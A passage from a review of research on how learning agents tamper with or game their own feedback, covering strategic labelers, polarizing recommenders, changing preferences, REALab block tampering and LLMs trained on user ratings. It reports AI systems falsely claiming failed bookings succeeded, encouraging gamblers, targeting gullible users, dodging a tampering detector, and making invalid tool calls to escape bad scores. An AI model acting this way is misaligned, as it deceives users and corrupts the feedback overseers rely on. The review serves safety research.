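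Shah's second objection is that the assumption may be false, and he is wary of building such assumptions into agents, especially for a temporary benefit. If θ is really 0.9 for team M and 0.1 for team T, an agent that uses the prior will conclude from the disagreement that its human is nearly indifferent. It will make 50 of each type, worth 50 to her, when 90 of type 1 would have been worth 81.

Ward replied that the post already listed both problems. He suggested that an agent might stay uncertain for longer if the human were also uncertain about the reward, or if preferences changed with time and context. He wasn't sure that he endorsed the shared value prior, but he thought an assumption about the training environment that encourages cooperation was the right type of solution, and he had struggled to think of a more robust one.

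The second objection seems more serious. If people's values are close, an agent gains little by manipulating somebody else's human. In the vaccine game, once both agents know their own humans' preferences exactly and these differ by less than 1/18, control over the other team's production is worth less than 5. It can be worth 90 when the humans have opposite preferences, but then the assumption that their values are close is false.

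Ward also proves that manipulation can make feedback useless to everyone who observes it. If a manipulator can make a person behave in any way it likes, and the behavior it chooses doesn't depend on what she wants, nobody can learn about her preferences from her behavior. An observer who can't tell whether she has been manipulated is in a similar position, even if she hasn't been. This weakens the shared value prior too, since the other human's answers are worth observing only if no third party has tampered with them.

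### People who misreport their preferences

People can also distort feedback without an agent's help. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), an early analysis of this, extends CIRL to one robot that serves several humans. The robot maximizes the sum of their rewards, but each human maximizes only her own, so the game is no longer fully cooperative. A person may do better by showing the robot preferences she doesn't have.

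Suppose two people show a robot how fast to drive, and it adopts the average. One drives at 40 km/h. The other wants the robot to drive at 60, so she drives at 80. Fickinger and colleagues show that the best exaggeration against a common family of algorithms, which match the average features of the demonstrations, can be computed in polynomial time, so computational difficulty does not protect these algorithms from such manipulation.

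In a grid world experiment in the first version of the paper, a person's best demonstration to the robot was the honest one when her partner's preferences overlapped with hers, but she gained by misleading the robot when her partner cared about something else entirely.

A theorem Allan Gibbard proved in 1978 limits what a better algorithm could do. Fickinger and colleagues apply it to rules that turn several people's demonstrations into robot behavior. For each person to have a best demonstration regardless of what the others do, the rule must be a random mixture of rules that allow only two possible outcomes and rules that let a single person choose the outcome.

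This theorem assumes that people care only about what the robot does afterwards. If a demonstration is also real work, a dishonest one gives the demonstrator a worse direct result. Let β be the weight she gives to the direct results of her demonstration relative to the robot's later behavior. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M and each person and the robot take one action, an inferior demonstration lowers her payoff by at least β, while the robot's action can raise it by at most M. Honesty is therefore best whenever β is greater than M. In a vote among three people on three options, one third of the possible preferences give a voter a reason to adapt her vote to the others' when β is 0, and one ninth do when β is 1.

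The paper's practical example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Within 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks by sending it many extreme messages. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such messages would have had consequences for the sender. People who rate a language model's outputs are closer to the pranksters, because choosing one answer over another has no consequences for them.

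### Strategic labelers

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study these raters, whom they call labelers. Each of k labelers compares pairs of behaviors, and the algorithm tries to find the policy with the highest average reward across all labelers. A labeler can misreport by answering as if she had a different reward function. An algorithm is strategyproof if no labeler can expect to gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

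They find that existing methods are not strategyproof, and they give a counterexample with two labelers. Suppose one labeler values only accuracy and the other only warmth. Answer a has 1/2 a unit of each, and answer b has 3/4 of a unit of accuracy and no warmth. If both labelers are honest, a is worth 1 in total and b is worth 3/4, so the algorithm picks a and each labeler gets 1/2. But if the first labeler pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes accuracy, a appears to be worth 0 to her. The reported total for a falls to 1/2, so the algorithm picks b, which gives her 3/4 and the other labeler nothing. A similar example works against a method that maximizes the reward of the worst-off labeler.

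A single strategic labeler can wipe out almost all of the total reward. In the paper's example, all the labelers but one like answer a, and the remaining one gets a tiny benefit from answer b. She claims a very strong preference for a feature that only b has and that nobody, including her, cares about. Her false preference is as strong as the others' real ones combined, so the algorithm chooses b and the total reward falls almost to zero.

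Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, where k is the number of labelers, even with unlimited data. The proof treats the choice of a policy as an election and uses Gibbard's results, which show that a strategyproof rule must let one labeler decide, restrict the choice to two options, or pick at random among rules of these kinds. Suppose ten labelers each have a different favorite policy worth 1 to them and close to 0 to the others, and all of them value the same compromise at 0.99. The compromise is worth 9.9 in total, while letting a randomly chosen labeler decide gives about 1. A rule restricted to two options does no better if the compromise isn't one of them, and with many possible compromises it usually won't be.

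The bound is for the worst set of preferences, so labelers who mostly agree may lose little or nothing. It also assumes that labelers' preferences can vary widely over at least three options and that the method can't pay them for honest answers. Payment might help, since *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes older schemes that use it to elicit truthful opinions that nobody can check.

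Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the bound by restricting the problem. Their algorithm estimates each labeler's reward function separately, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses a policy cautiously to allow for errors in the estimates. The median limits the effect of exaggeration. If three labelers give warmth weights of −1, 2 and 3, the median is 2, and it stays at 2 even if the third claims 1,000. The average would rise from about 1.3 to about 334.

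This works only if the system can adjust each feature independently, so it does not work for the choice between answers a and b above. Under that condition, the most a labeler can gain by misreporting shrinks as she makes more comparisons, provided the comparisons cover the possible policies well. The policy approaches the best one as the number of labelers grows, if the number of comparisons per labeler also grows fast enough.

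A later result makes ordinary RLHF look less vulnerable. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study rules that settle each comparison by a vote. Under the paper's assumptions, these rules are strategyproof because they count only which option a person prefers, so exaggerating the strength of a preference has no effect. RLHF that pools everyone's labels behaves like a voting rule of this kind if labelers always choose the option they prefer and the training questions match those the model gets in use. If labelers' answers instead vary with the strength of their preferences, a labeler can exaggerate by giving the same answer every time.

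Voting can still produce bad outcomes, since a majority with weak preferences can override a minority with strong ones. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that one of these voting rules, letting a randomly chosen labeler decide, can lose almost all of the achievable welfare. But on four sets of real choices, including 2,387 people's ratings of language model responses, the rule lost only a limited fraction.

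Their result also concerns a model that keeps some randomness in its answers. A system that always picks the highest-scoring output is more like an election, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses an incentive to misreport in that setting. When labelers differ in ways the data don't record, standard reward learning can rank outputs as a Borda count would, which gives each option points based on its place in every voter's ranking. A voter in a Borda count can help her favorite by ranking its closest rival last.

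### Tampering and misreporting in the diagram

In the reward modeling diagram with a human decision maker, the agent's tampering and the labeler's misreporting affect the feedback, D_2, through different paths.

| Who distorts the feedback | Path | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tampers | A_1 → S_2 → O_2^H ⇢ D_2 → R_2 | The human may answer honestly, but she is judging misleading evidence |
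| Another team's agent manipulates | A^M ⇢ D^T ⇢ A^T → R^M | The human answers to suit somebody else |
| The labeler misreports | D_2 ⇢ A_2 → S_3 → U_3^H | The human sees accurate evidence and reports preferences that she doesn't have |

The agent's path runs from its decision through the feedback to its reward. The labeler's path runs from the feedback through the agent's next action to her utility. With several labelers, each has her own preferences, feedback and utility nodes, but all their feedback influences the same action, so one labeler's misreport can change the outcome for everyone.

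Tampering by the agent and misreporting by labelers need different fixes. The method that Kleine Buening and colleagues analyze collects all its feedback before the agent starts to act, which rules out tampering, but labelers can still misreport. A strategyproof rule gives labelers a reason to report what they believe, but it doesn't help when the agent has misled them. A labeler who wrongly believes that the robot hand is holding the object will report that it is.

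## People whose preferences the agent can change

Every diagram so far assumes that an agent can't change what people actually want, and the guarantee for direct learners depends on this assumption. But people's preferences do change, and a system they use every day may be one of the causes.

To draw this, we replace Θ^H with one circle per step, Θ_1^H, Θ_2^H and Θ_3^H. An arrow runs from each circle to the next, because people mostly go on wanting what they wanted before. Another runs from each action to the preferences that follow it. The reward at each step now depends on the preferences at that step, so a direct learner has the path

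A_1 → Θ_2^H → R_2.

By the first rule, the diagram admits a control incentive over the human's preferences. The second rule doesn't reduce this to an incentive to gain information, because none of the agent's actions lies between Θ_2^H and R_2. In reward modeling, the path also passes through D_2, giving A_1 → Θ_2^H → D_2 → R_2.

The example with the fool shows how much protection is lost. Suppose he is persuasive, and the agent can use one action to introduce him to the user, who then really prefers rocks. She wanted diamonds at first, and a search finds one 25% of the time. With ten actions, searching every time is worth 2.5 on average, while introducing the fool and then collecting rocks is worth 9. With n actions, the agent makes the introduction whenever the probability of finding a diamond is below (n − 1)/n, the same threshold as for a face-value learner.

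If the agent changes people's preferences so that the reward model becomes easier to satisfy, their feedback is still true and the model is still accurate. Developers who check whether people's answers match their preferences would find nothing wrong.

### A recommender that polarizes its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, analyze a case of this kind, a media platform that recommends articles. The platform's state records what it has recommended and what the user has clicked. They argue that this record is not enough to predict clicks. Suppose Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the photos. The state is the same for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

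The diagram therefore needs a circle for the user's hidden opinions, with an arrow from the previous recommendation and another to the next state, which gives the path A_1 → Θ_2^H → S_3 → R_3. The opinions affect how the user responds, not how the system turns clicks into reward, so Kasirzadeh and Evans classify the problem as tampering with the transition function. They argue that three remedies for reward tampering don't work here: TI-considering planning, direct learning and imagined feedback under a safe policy. All three assume that the hidden preferences don't affect the next state, but a recommender's state consists of clicks, which depend on those preferences.

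"User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems" defines user tampering in two stages. Tampering is "learnable" if the system can influence the user's opinions and would get more reward by doing so. The system "exploits" it if, in some state, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend under the same training if recommendations had no effect on opinions.

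Their simulation tests whether a learning algorithm reaches the second stage. The system makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a reward of 1 for each click. A user's opinions consist of three click probabilities, one for each source. The five training users range from a strong left-winger (0.4, 0.1, 0.1) through a centrist (0.2, 0.4, 0.2) to a strong right-winger (0.1, 0.1, 0.4). Whenever a partisan user sees content from the opposing side, their probability of clicking on their own side's content rises by a random factor, up to a maximum of 0.75. The rule simplifies research findings that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

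Polarizing a user can increase clicks. Suppose for illustration that each right-wing article shown to the strong left-winger raises the probability of clicking a left-wing article by 10%. Showing only left-wing articles would get 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. Showing seven right-wing articles first would get only 0.7 clicks but raise the probability to 0.75, so the remaining 23 left-wing articles would get 17.25, for a total of 17.95.

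Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning agent that, with left-wing users, spent roughly the first quarter of the episode finding out what they liked, the second quarter showing them mainly right-wing content, and the second half showing them mainly left-wing content. It showed right-wing users the two kinds of content in the opposite order. It showed the centrist user, whom the simulated effect doesn't change, content that user already liked. The agent followed the same three phases with users who weren't in its training.

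The experimenters wrote the polarizing effect into the simulation, so the result shows that a standard algorithm will find and use such an effect, not how strong it is in real people. A crude baseline, which recommends at random for ten steps and then sticks with the most successful source, earned similar rewards. The experimenters take this as a further reason for concern, since training kept producing the manipulative policy even though other policies did about as well. But the baseline also polarizes partisan users, because about a third of its random recommendations are opposing content. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much a recommender that left opinions alone would earn.

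Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding predicted clicks instead of real ones. Kasirzadeh and Evans also object to this repair, because a fixed model goes out of date. If a user becomes interested in politics on their own, the system will keep recommending as if they hadn't. *Discovering Agents* (2022) examines the common case in which the click model learns from past users, whom recommendations had already affected. If people reacted to recommendations differently, the data, the model and the system's choices would all change. On one plausible interpretation, a system that adapts like this is influencing people in a goal-directed way, even though the diagram for a single user has no path from recommendations to reward through the user's opinions.

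### Whose preferences should count

If a person's preferences change, "do what the human wants" no longer specifies a single objective. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* models changing preferences with a dynamic reward Markov decision process. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) determines both the next state and the next preferences, and each possible set of preferences θ has its own reward function. The process doesn't specify which θ's reward function should score a given step. A problem is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best according to every reward function the person might come to have.

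An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. A service picks one video for a user on each of two evenings. She likes cooking videos now but, if left to herself, would prefer gardening videos by the second evening. A gossip video on the first evening would get her hooked on gossip, and a conspiracy video would make her a believer. Cooking and gardening videos don't affect her tastes. The table shows how she would rate each video with each set of tastes.

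| Video | Tastes on the first evening | Tastes she would develop on her own | Tastes after gossip | Tastes after conspiracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Gardening | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Gossip | 3 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Conspiracy | −5 | −5 | −5 | 10 |

The service could score both evenings by her initial tastes, both by her final tastes, each by her tastes that evening, or each by the tastes she would have had without its influence.

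| Plan | Initial | Current | Final | Uninfluenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking twice | 10 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Cooking, then gardening | 7 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Gossip twice | 6 | 12 | 18 | 5 |
| Conspiracy twice | −10 | 5 | 20 | −10 |

Each standard has a different best plan. The service knows her tastes exactly, so more feedback wouldn't settle which standard to use. A direct learner that scores each evening by her tastes that evening shows her gossip. With ten evenings, it would choose conspiracy videos instead, because the first evening scores −5 and the other nine score 10 each, for a total of 85 compared with 84 for gossip.

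The 2024 paper proves a general result about an agent that can irreversibly switch a person from one set of preferences to another. If the long-run average reward after the switch is higher than the best average without it, an agent scored by the preferences she holds at each step will make the switch once the horizon is long enough. In the paper's example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He initially rates exposure at −100 and being left alone at 10, but once he has become a conspiracy theorist he rates further exposure at 100. Over three steps, exposing him earns a total of 100 and leaving him alone earns 30.

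Shorter horizons are not always safer. Clickbait attracts attention now but reduces trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will use it when a system that looks further ahead would not.

Scoring everything by a person's initial preferences also causes problems. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would dislike being one. A system that uses his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there while his new preferences rate every step at −10. His later preferences don't affect the system's reward, so it has no control incentive over them, and the change in his preferences is a side effect. The paper therefore uses a wider notion of incentive, which covers any objective whose best policies all make preferences develop differently from how they would if the system did nothing.

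The initial standard can also lock in preferences. If the system learns its reward when Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, it will keep him one, and draw him back if he recovers. Collecting new feedback may not help, because he will ask for more of the same. This problem limits the protection that TI-ignoring planning offers.

### Eight objectives and a trade-off

The paper compares eight objectives.

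| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Does the same, and ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | Locks preferences in, and pushes Derek into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Still pushes Derek into poetry, and still uses clickbait |
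| Constrained real-time reward | Those at that step, using only policies that leave the development of preferences unchanged | Does nothing in most of the examples |
| Myopic reward | Those at that step, looking one step ahead | Uses clickbait, and gives up long-term planning |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | All of them: each must rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing | Often allows only doing nothing |

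"UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, and "Pareto" means that no other policy passing the test is better by one set of preferences without being worse by another. The designers must decide what counts as doing nothing, but not which preferences are legitimate. In the video example, suppose the user would have watched a cooking video and then a gardening video without the service. Only plans with one of each pass the test, so the service can't improve on her own choices. If she would otherwise have watched nothing, worth 0 by every standard, showing her gossip twice also passes.

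The paper concludes that designers have to trade off two risks. If they insist on benefits that nobody could dispute, the system may be almost useless, and if they judge which influence is acceptable, they may get it wrong. The examples are tiny and assume that the designers know how preferences change, but the paper points out that having to learn how they change would only make the problem harder.

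No formula based on the ratings alone can avoid the judgment. The paper describes an AI trainer that can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on her phone. She objects to the nudge while tired but approves of it once energized, and her ratings are identical to Bob's. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but a formula that uses only their ratings must treat them alike.

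### Not trying to influence people

A designer might instead try to remove the agent's reason to influence preferences. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* calls a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action, and gives political beliefs as a possible example. In the model that defines the agent's objective, the method cuts the arrows from actions to the delicate part and gives that part the values it would have had under a default action. In the video example, with her natural tastes as the default, the service shows cooking and then gardening.

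Ward, Everitt and colleagues contrast path-specific objectives with penalizing an agent for its impact on people's preferences. A penalized agent has a reason to keep those preferences at the baseline, so it may prevent someone from developing new interests. An agent with a path-specific objective neither promotes nor prevents such changes.

The agent can still change people by accident, so the method is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. The 2022 paper compares a stable system to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right spots but survives fumbling. Whether people's opinions are stable in this sense is an open question. Ward and his co-authors note that path-specific objectives don't address echo chambers, where preferences drift without anyone trying to change them.

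### Teaching, persuasion and manipulation

Sometimes people want to be influenced. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, point out that schools deliberately cultivate fairness and self-control, and that public health campaigns try to change people's desire to smoke. They argue that designers should govern how preferences develop instead of treating them as fixed targets, so that people endorse the changes on reflection and remain protected from manipulation.

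Preferences that an AI system hasn't influenced aren't necessarily ideal either. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) finds that some participants' moral preferences changed over time because they had come to consider fewer factors in their decisions. It isn't obvious that a system should follow such a change.

To distinguish manipulation from other influence, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) review definitions from philosophy and computer science in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* and find four recurring criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

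Influence diagrams help to find incentives, but a system without one may still manipulate people by chance or by imitating manipulative text.

Intent requires that the system influence people as part of a systematic pattern that serves its objective. There is no agreed way to measure this, but the definition of exploiting user tampering suggests checking whether the system would act differently if its actions didn't change the user. In the video example, if gossip didn't change the user's tastes, the service would do best by showing cooking and then gardening. It shows gossip because of its effect on her, which looks like intent. But a tutoring program that chooses math exercises for what they teach would also choose differently if they taught nothing. The incentive and intent criteria therefore can't distinguish teaching from manipulation, so the other two criteria are needed to do that.

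Influence is covert to the extent that the person is unaware of it. For Carroll and colleagues, influence that someone knows about is persuasion if she accepts it and coercion if she doesn't. But it is unclear what she has to know. She may know that a service recommends videos without knowing how it chooses them, and sometimes its designers don't know either. Asking people whether a system has changed them may also prompt them to say yes.

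The difference between the math tutor and the conspiracy videos is harm, but harm is hard to define without deciding which preferences count. On one definition, an action harms someone if she would have been better off overall without it. If the viewer is judged by the tastes she would have developed on her own, the gossip plan harms her, because it is worth 4 and her own choices are worth 7. The plan does not harm her by the tastes she has after gossip, since it is then worth 18 and her own choices 4. The definition also requires a baseline, which for a recommender could be random videos, a competitor's service or no service at all.

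Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how they would like to be influenced, for example how much time they want to spend on a platform next month, and asking again after a change whether they approve of it. A student who signs up for a math course would probably say yes both times. The viewer would refuse the conspiracy videos beforehand but approve of them afterwards because they had influenced her. Even an answer given beforehand depends on when the person is asked, since Diana might refuse a nudge while she is tired, although she signed up for the trainer a week earlier. Carroll and colleagues add that a platform that earns money from people's attention has a conflict of interest in acting on the answers.

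## Experiments with learners that can affect their own feedback

A diagram can show that a learner could gain by influencing its feedback, but finding out whether a real learner does so takes an experiment. The learner must be able to change the feedback that trains it. The experimenters also need a comparison, such as a similar learner that can't gain this way, to tell whether the learner changed its feedback for the sake of reward or by accident. The first of these experiments used agents in simulated rooms, and later ones used language models that learn from their users' reactions.

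### Feedback stored in movable blocks

In most simulated environments, the reward reaches the agent through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) removes this channel. Its platform stores each number in a "register" as the distance between two blocks. A program standing in for the human supervisor writes a number by placing the second block, and the agent reads the number one simulation step later.

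Suppose the program writes a reward of 1. If the agent pushes the second block five units further away, it reads 6, but the program puts the block back at the next step. If the agent instead pushes the first block five units in the opposite direction, it also reads 6. Every later reading is then 5 too high, because the program places the second block relative to the first one's original position. Kumar and colleagues use the brief error to represent one corrupted answer from a user and the lasting error to represent a change in the user's preferences.

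They describe the setting as a corrupt-feedback Markov decision process. At step t the agent takes an action A_t and also submits a query K_t, such as an action it wants the supervisor to judge. The feedback then passes through two functions:

- D_{t+1} = δ(S_t, K_t) is the supervisor's true feedback.
- D̃_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1}) is the feedback the agent observes.

The agent's designer chooses the feedback function δ, but the corruption function c is part of the environment. Because S_{t+1} depends on A_t, the diagram contains the path A_t → S_{t+1} → D̃_{t+1}. The agent learns directly from D̃_{t+1}, without a reward model. Displacing the first block still has an effect like corrupting a reward model, because it changes every later score.

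Experimenters use the true reward only to evaluate the agent, which never observes it. They can therefore measure how well the agent did the task and, separately, how far each observed number differs from the one the supervisor wrote. Kumar and colleagues have no principled way to tell active tampering from carelessness with the blocks, so they recommend comparing each agent with a baseline.

### Asking about an action the agent did not take

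*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tests a remedy in REALab. In the main task, an agent collects small apples worth 1 each. It can also unlock a door and take a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode.

The first of the remedy's two changes is that the supervisor gives approval instead of reward, scoring how good an action is, including its long-term consequences. The agent can then maximize the score for the current step alone, but it still gains by moving a block if that raises the current reading.

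The second change, decoupling, deals with this problem. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It takes one, asks the supervisor about the other, and uses the answer to adjust only the probability of the action it asked about.

A made-up example shows why this works. The agent can collect an apple, which has an approval of 1, or push a block, which has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to the number the supervisor writes. It currently chooses each action half the time.

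| Which action the feedback is about | Average reading for "collect" | Average reading for "push" |
|---|---|---|
| The action taken | 1 | 10 |
| An independently drawn action | 6 | 5 |

In the first row, only pushing gets the extra 10, so the agent learns to push. In the second row, the agent has pushed the block half the time regardless of which action it asks about, so the average for each action rises by 5. Collecting still averages 1 more than pushing, which is the true difference in approval.

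The general proof for policy gradient learning, which directly adjusts the parameters of the policy, has the same structure. Let k be the action the agent asks about in state s, and let c be the amount that tampering adds to the reading. The average update is proportional to

E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k | s)].

The last term splits into two factors because the agent draws k independently of the action that causes the tampering. The second factor is zero because the action probabilities sum to 1, so raising some lowers others by the same total. The rest of the expression is the update the agent would receive from uncorrupted feedback.

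The algorithm therefore doesn't maximize the feedback it observes. In the example, always pushing gives an average reading of 10 and always collecting gives 1, but decoupled updates move the agent toward collecting. A diagram that treats the whole policy as one decision and the observed feedback as its utility would still admit a control incentive over the feedback. Uesato and colleagues warn that one can't always infer what an algorithm optimizes from the feedback it receives.

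Most agents trained for about 100 million steps, and the agents that learned from observed reward trained for three times as long. An episode counted as tampering if a reading ever differed from the written value by more than 10.

| What the agent learned from | Steps optimized | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, bypassing the blocks | whole episode | 6% | 14.8 |
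| Reward read from the blocks | whole episode | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | whole episode | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | one | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | one | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval of an independent action, policy gradient | one | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval of an independent action, Q-learning | one | 12% | 11.9 |

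The agent in the first row gains nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% is the rate of accidental tampering. The agent in the second row went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. The agents that learned from approval of their own actions collected apples until they came close to a register, and then picked it up. Decoupling reduced the policy gradient agent's tampering to the accidental rate. Comparing the second-row agent with the approval agents doesn't isolate the effect of the one-step horizon, because the kind of feedback changed too.

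The tampering detector flagged every tampering episode of an agent it hadn't seen before. But an agent trained with the detector as a penalty learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without being flagged.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the feedback for every query. If pushing the block adds 10 only to answers about pushing, the average reading for "push" is 10 times the probability of pushing, and the agent learns to push whenever that probability is above 0.1. Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing" and suspect that their method can tolerate them if the agent rarely takes them. The supervisor in the experiments was a program built from the agent in the first row, so it could already do the task, whereas a human supervisor would have to judge actions whose results she never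 sees.

The 2025 training method MONA also uses the one-step horizon with approval. Decoupling is harder to apply to a conversation, because a user has to read a reply to rate it, and the reply influences her as she reads it. Asking her to rate a different reply just exposes her to that reply's influence.

### Language models and simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the current model held a batch of conversations of one or two turns, and another language model, playing the user, rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers labeled the top sixteenth of conversations thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs down, then trained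 the model on these labels before the next round.

The model could affect its ratings only through what it wrote, but it did so in several ways. In one setting, a user asks for a booking and can't see that the booking tool has failed. Users rated honest error messages badly, and the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In another, users want encouragement for a harmful habit such as gambling, and the model learned to give it. Before training, the model behaved acceptably in almost all of these conversations. The harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training.

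The researchers then made only some of the users "gameable", meaning they could give good ratings to harmful replies. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in them while giving the rest appropriate advice.

Harmful replies can raise a model's average rating even when only 2% of users are gameable. Suppose a harmful reply gains g rating points from a gameable user and loses l points with anyone else. If the model can't tell users apart, harmful replies raise the average only when 0.02g exceeds 0.98l, so the gain has to be more than 49 times the loss. If it can tell them apart, any gain is enough, because it can give harmful replies only to gameable users.

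In most of these tests the model saw a description of the user, which hinted that gameable users were gullible. Williams and colleagues tested whether this hint was necessary. When the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to use the color. When both groups opened with identical messages, the model had to work out during the conversation who was gameable. In that test it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. These comparisons are good evidence that the model used the path through the ratings, since its behavior followed whatever predicted a user's response.

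Two remedies had mixed results. Adding safety data, even when it made up three quarters of the training set, barely reduced harmful replies to users with harmful habits, though it improved scores on public tests for flattery and toxicity. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of making them.

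Williams and colleagues call this behavior "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting influence, such as changing what someone wants. In their simulation, the way users rate replies never changes. The false booking report still counts as feedback tampering under the wider definition, because it corrupts the evidence behind the rating. Encouraging a gambler who wanted encouragement is a less clear case, since the rating accurately reflects how the user felt at that moment.

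*PRISM-X* (2026) compares simulated users with people in conversations with language models and finds that simulated users are more flattering and more eager for a relationship from the start. In human conversations, relationship-seeking by either side predicted more of it from the other. Simulated users' relationship-seeking stayed high whatever the model did, while the model's gradually declined. Williams and colleagues used different simulators, but these findings are still a reason not to read the rates above as estimates for real users. Williams and colleagues don't claim that they are, and acknowledge that some settings are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails.

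### Training on real reactions

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on a million logged replies from Meta's chatbot to predict which ones users would react to with a heart. About 0.1% of replies get one. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for about 10,000 steps on a mixture of this reward and rewards for helpfulness and safety, optimizing a single reply in each training example. They gave the heart reward a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and tested the resulting models on real users, with at least a million prompts for each model.

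| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% | baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

Users often leave a heart when they end a conversation, so in the logged data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get a heart. The model with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye at every turn for no reason. Most of the visible change was a more cheerful tone, so goodbyes probably explain only part of the 28%.

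The feedback path was incomplete here because the reward model had finished training before any users talked to the new model. The hearts in the live test measured the result but weren't used for training. The needless farewells exploited a fixed and faulty reward model, which is reward gaming without feedback tampering.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a system in which users' conversations with a chat model slowly feed back into its training. Between January 2024 and April 2025, its developers built 15 versions of the model, which plays characters, using conversations with earlier versions to help train later ones. For each version, they used reinforcement learning to optimize only the last reply in a recorded conversation, which a reward model scored. They then compared the new version with the old one on live users for a week.

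Such training went wrong with version 12. The reward model scored its replies above those of version 11 in 70.7% of cases on user conversations, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On the developers' internal conversations, the figure was only 43.7%. In the live test, the measure of how many users engaged rose by just 0.05%, and the measure of how much they engaged fell by 2.9%. Version 12 had overfitted the reward model without becoming more engaging to users, so this was another case of gaming a fixed score. The developers now treat win rates above 65% as a warning.

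Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, works on a much shorter cycle. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that the company converts users' responses to its Composer model into rewards, updates the model, tests it, and can release a new version about every five hours. In a live comparison, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in their code.

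Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad feedback. The company discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. The model began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures didn't count against it. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could lose reward only for code it had written. Both behaviors are forms of feedback prevention, and they arose in a product with real users. The company fixed the first by counting invalid calls as failures and the second by changing the reward function. The company doesn't report how often either happened.

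Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch, because people who are trying to get work done will complain. That is plausible for a trick that leaves the work undone. But until they discover the truth, users are less likely to complain about a reply that misleads them into being satisfied, like the false booking reports in the simulation.

### How the systems depart from the diagrams

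In the three-step diagram, feedback updates the reward at every step and the agent plans over the whole episode, but few of these systems have both features.

| System | When new feedback reaches the learner | What the learner optimizes | Can its behavior affect its later training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALab agent trained on observed reward | every step | reward over the episode | yes |
| Williams and colleagues | every round | ratings over one or two turns | yes, through simulated users |
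| Han and colleagues | once, before optimization | one reply | no |
| *CharacterFlywheel* | between versions | one reply | yes, through the next version's data |
| Composer | about every five hours | reward from users' responses, usually within an hour | yes |

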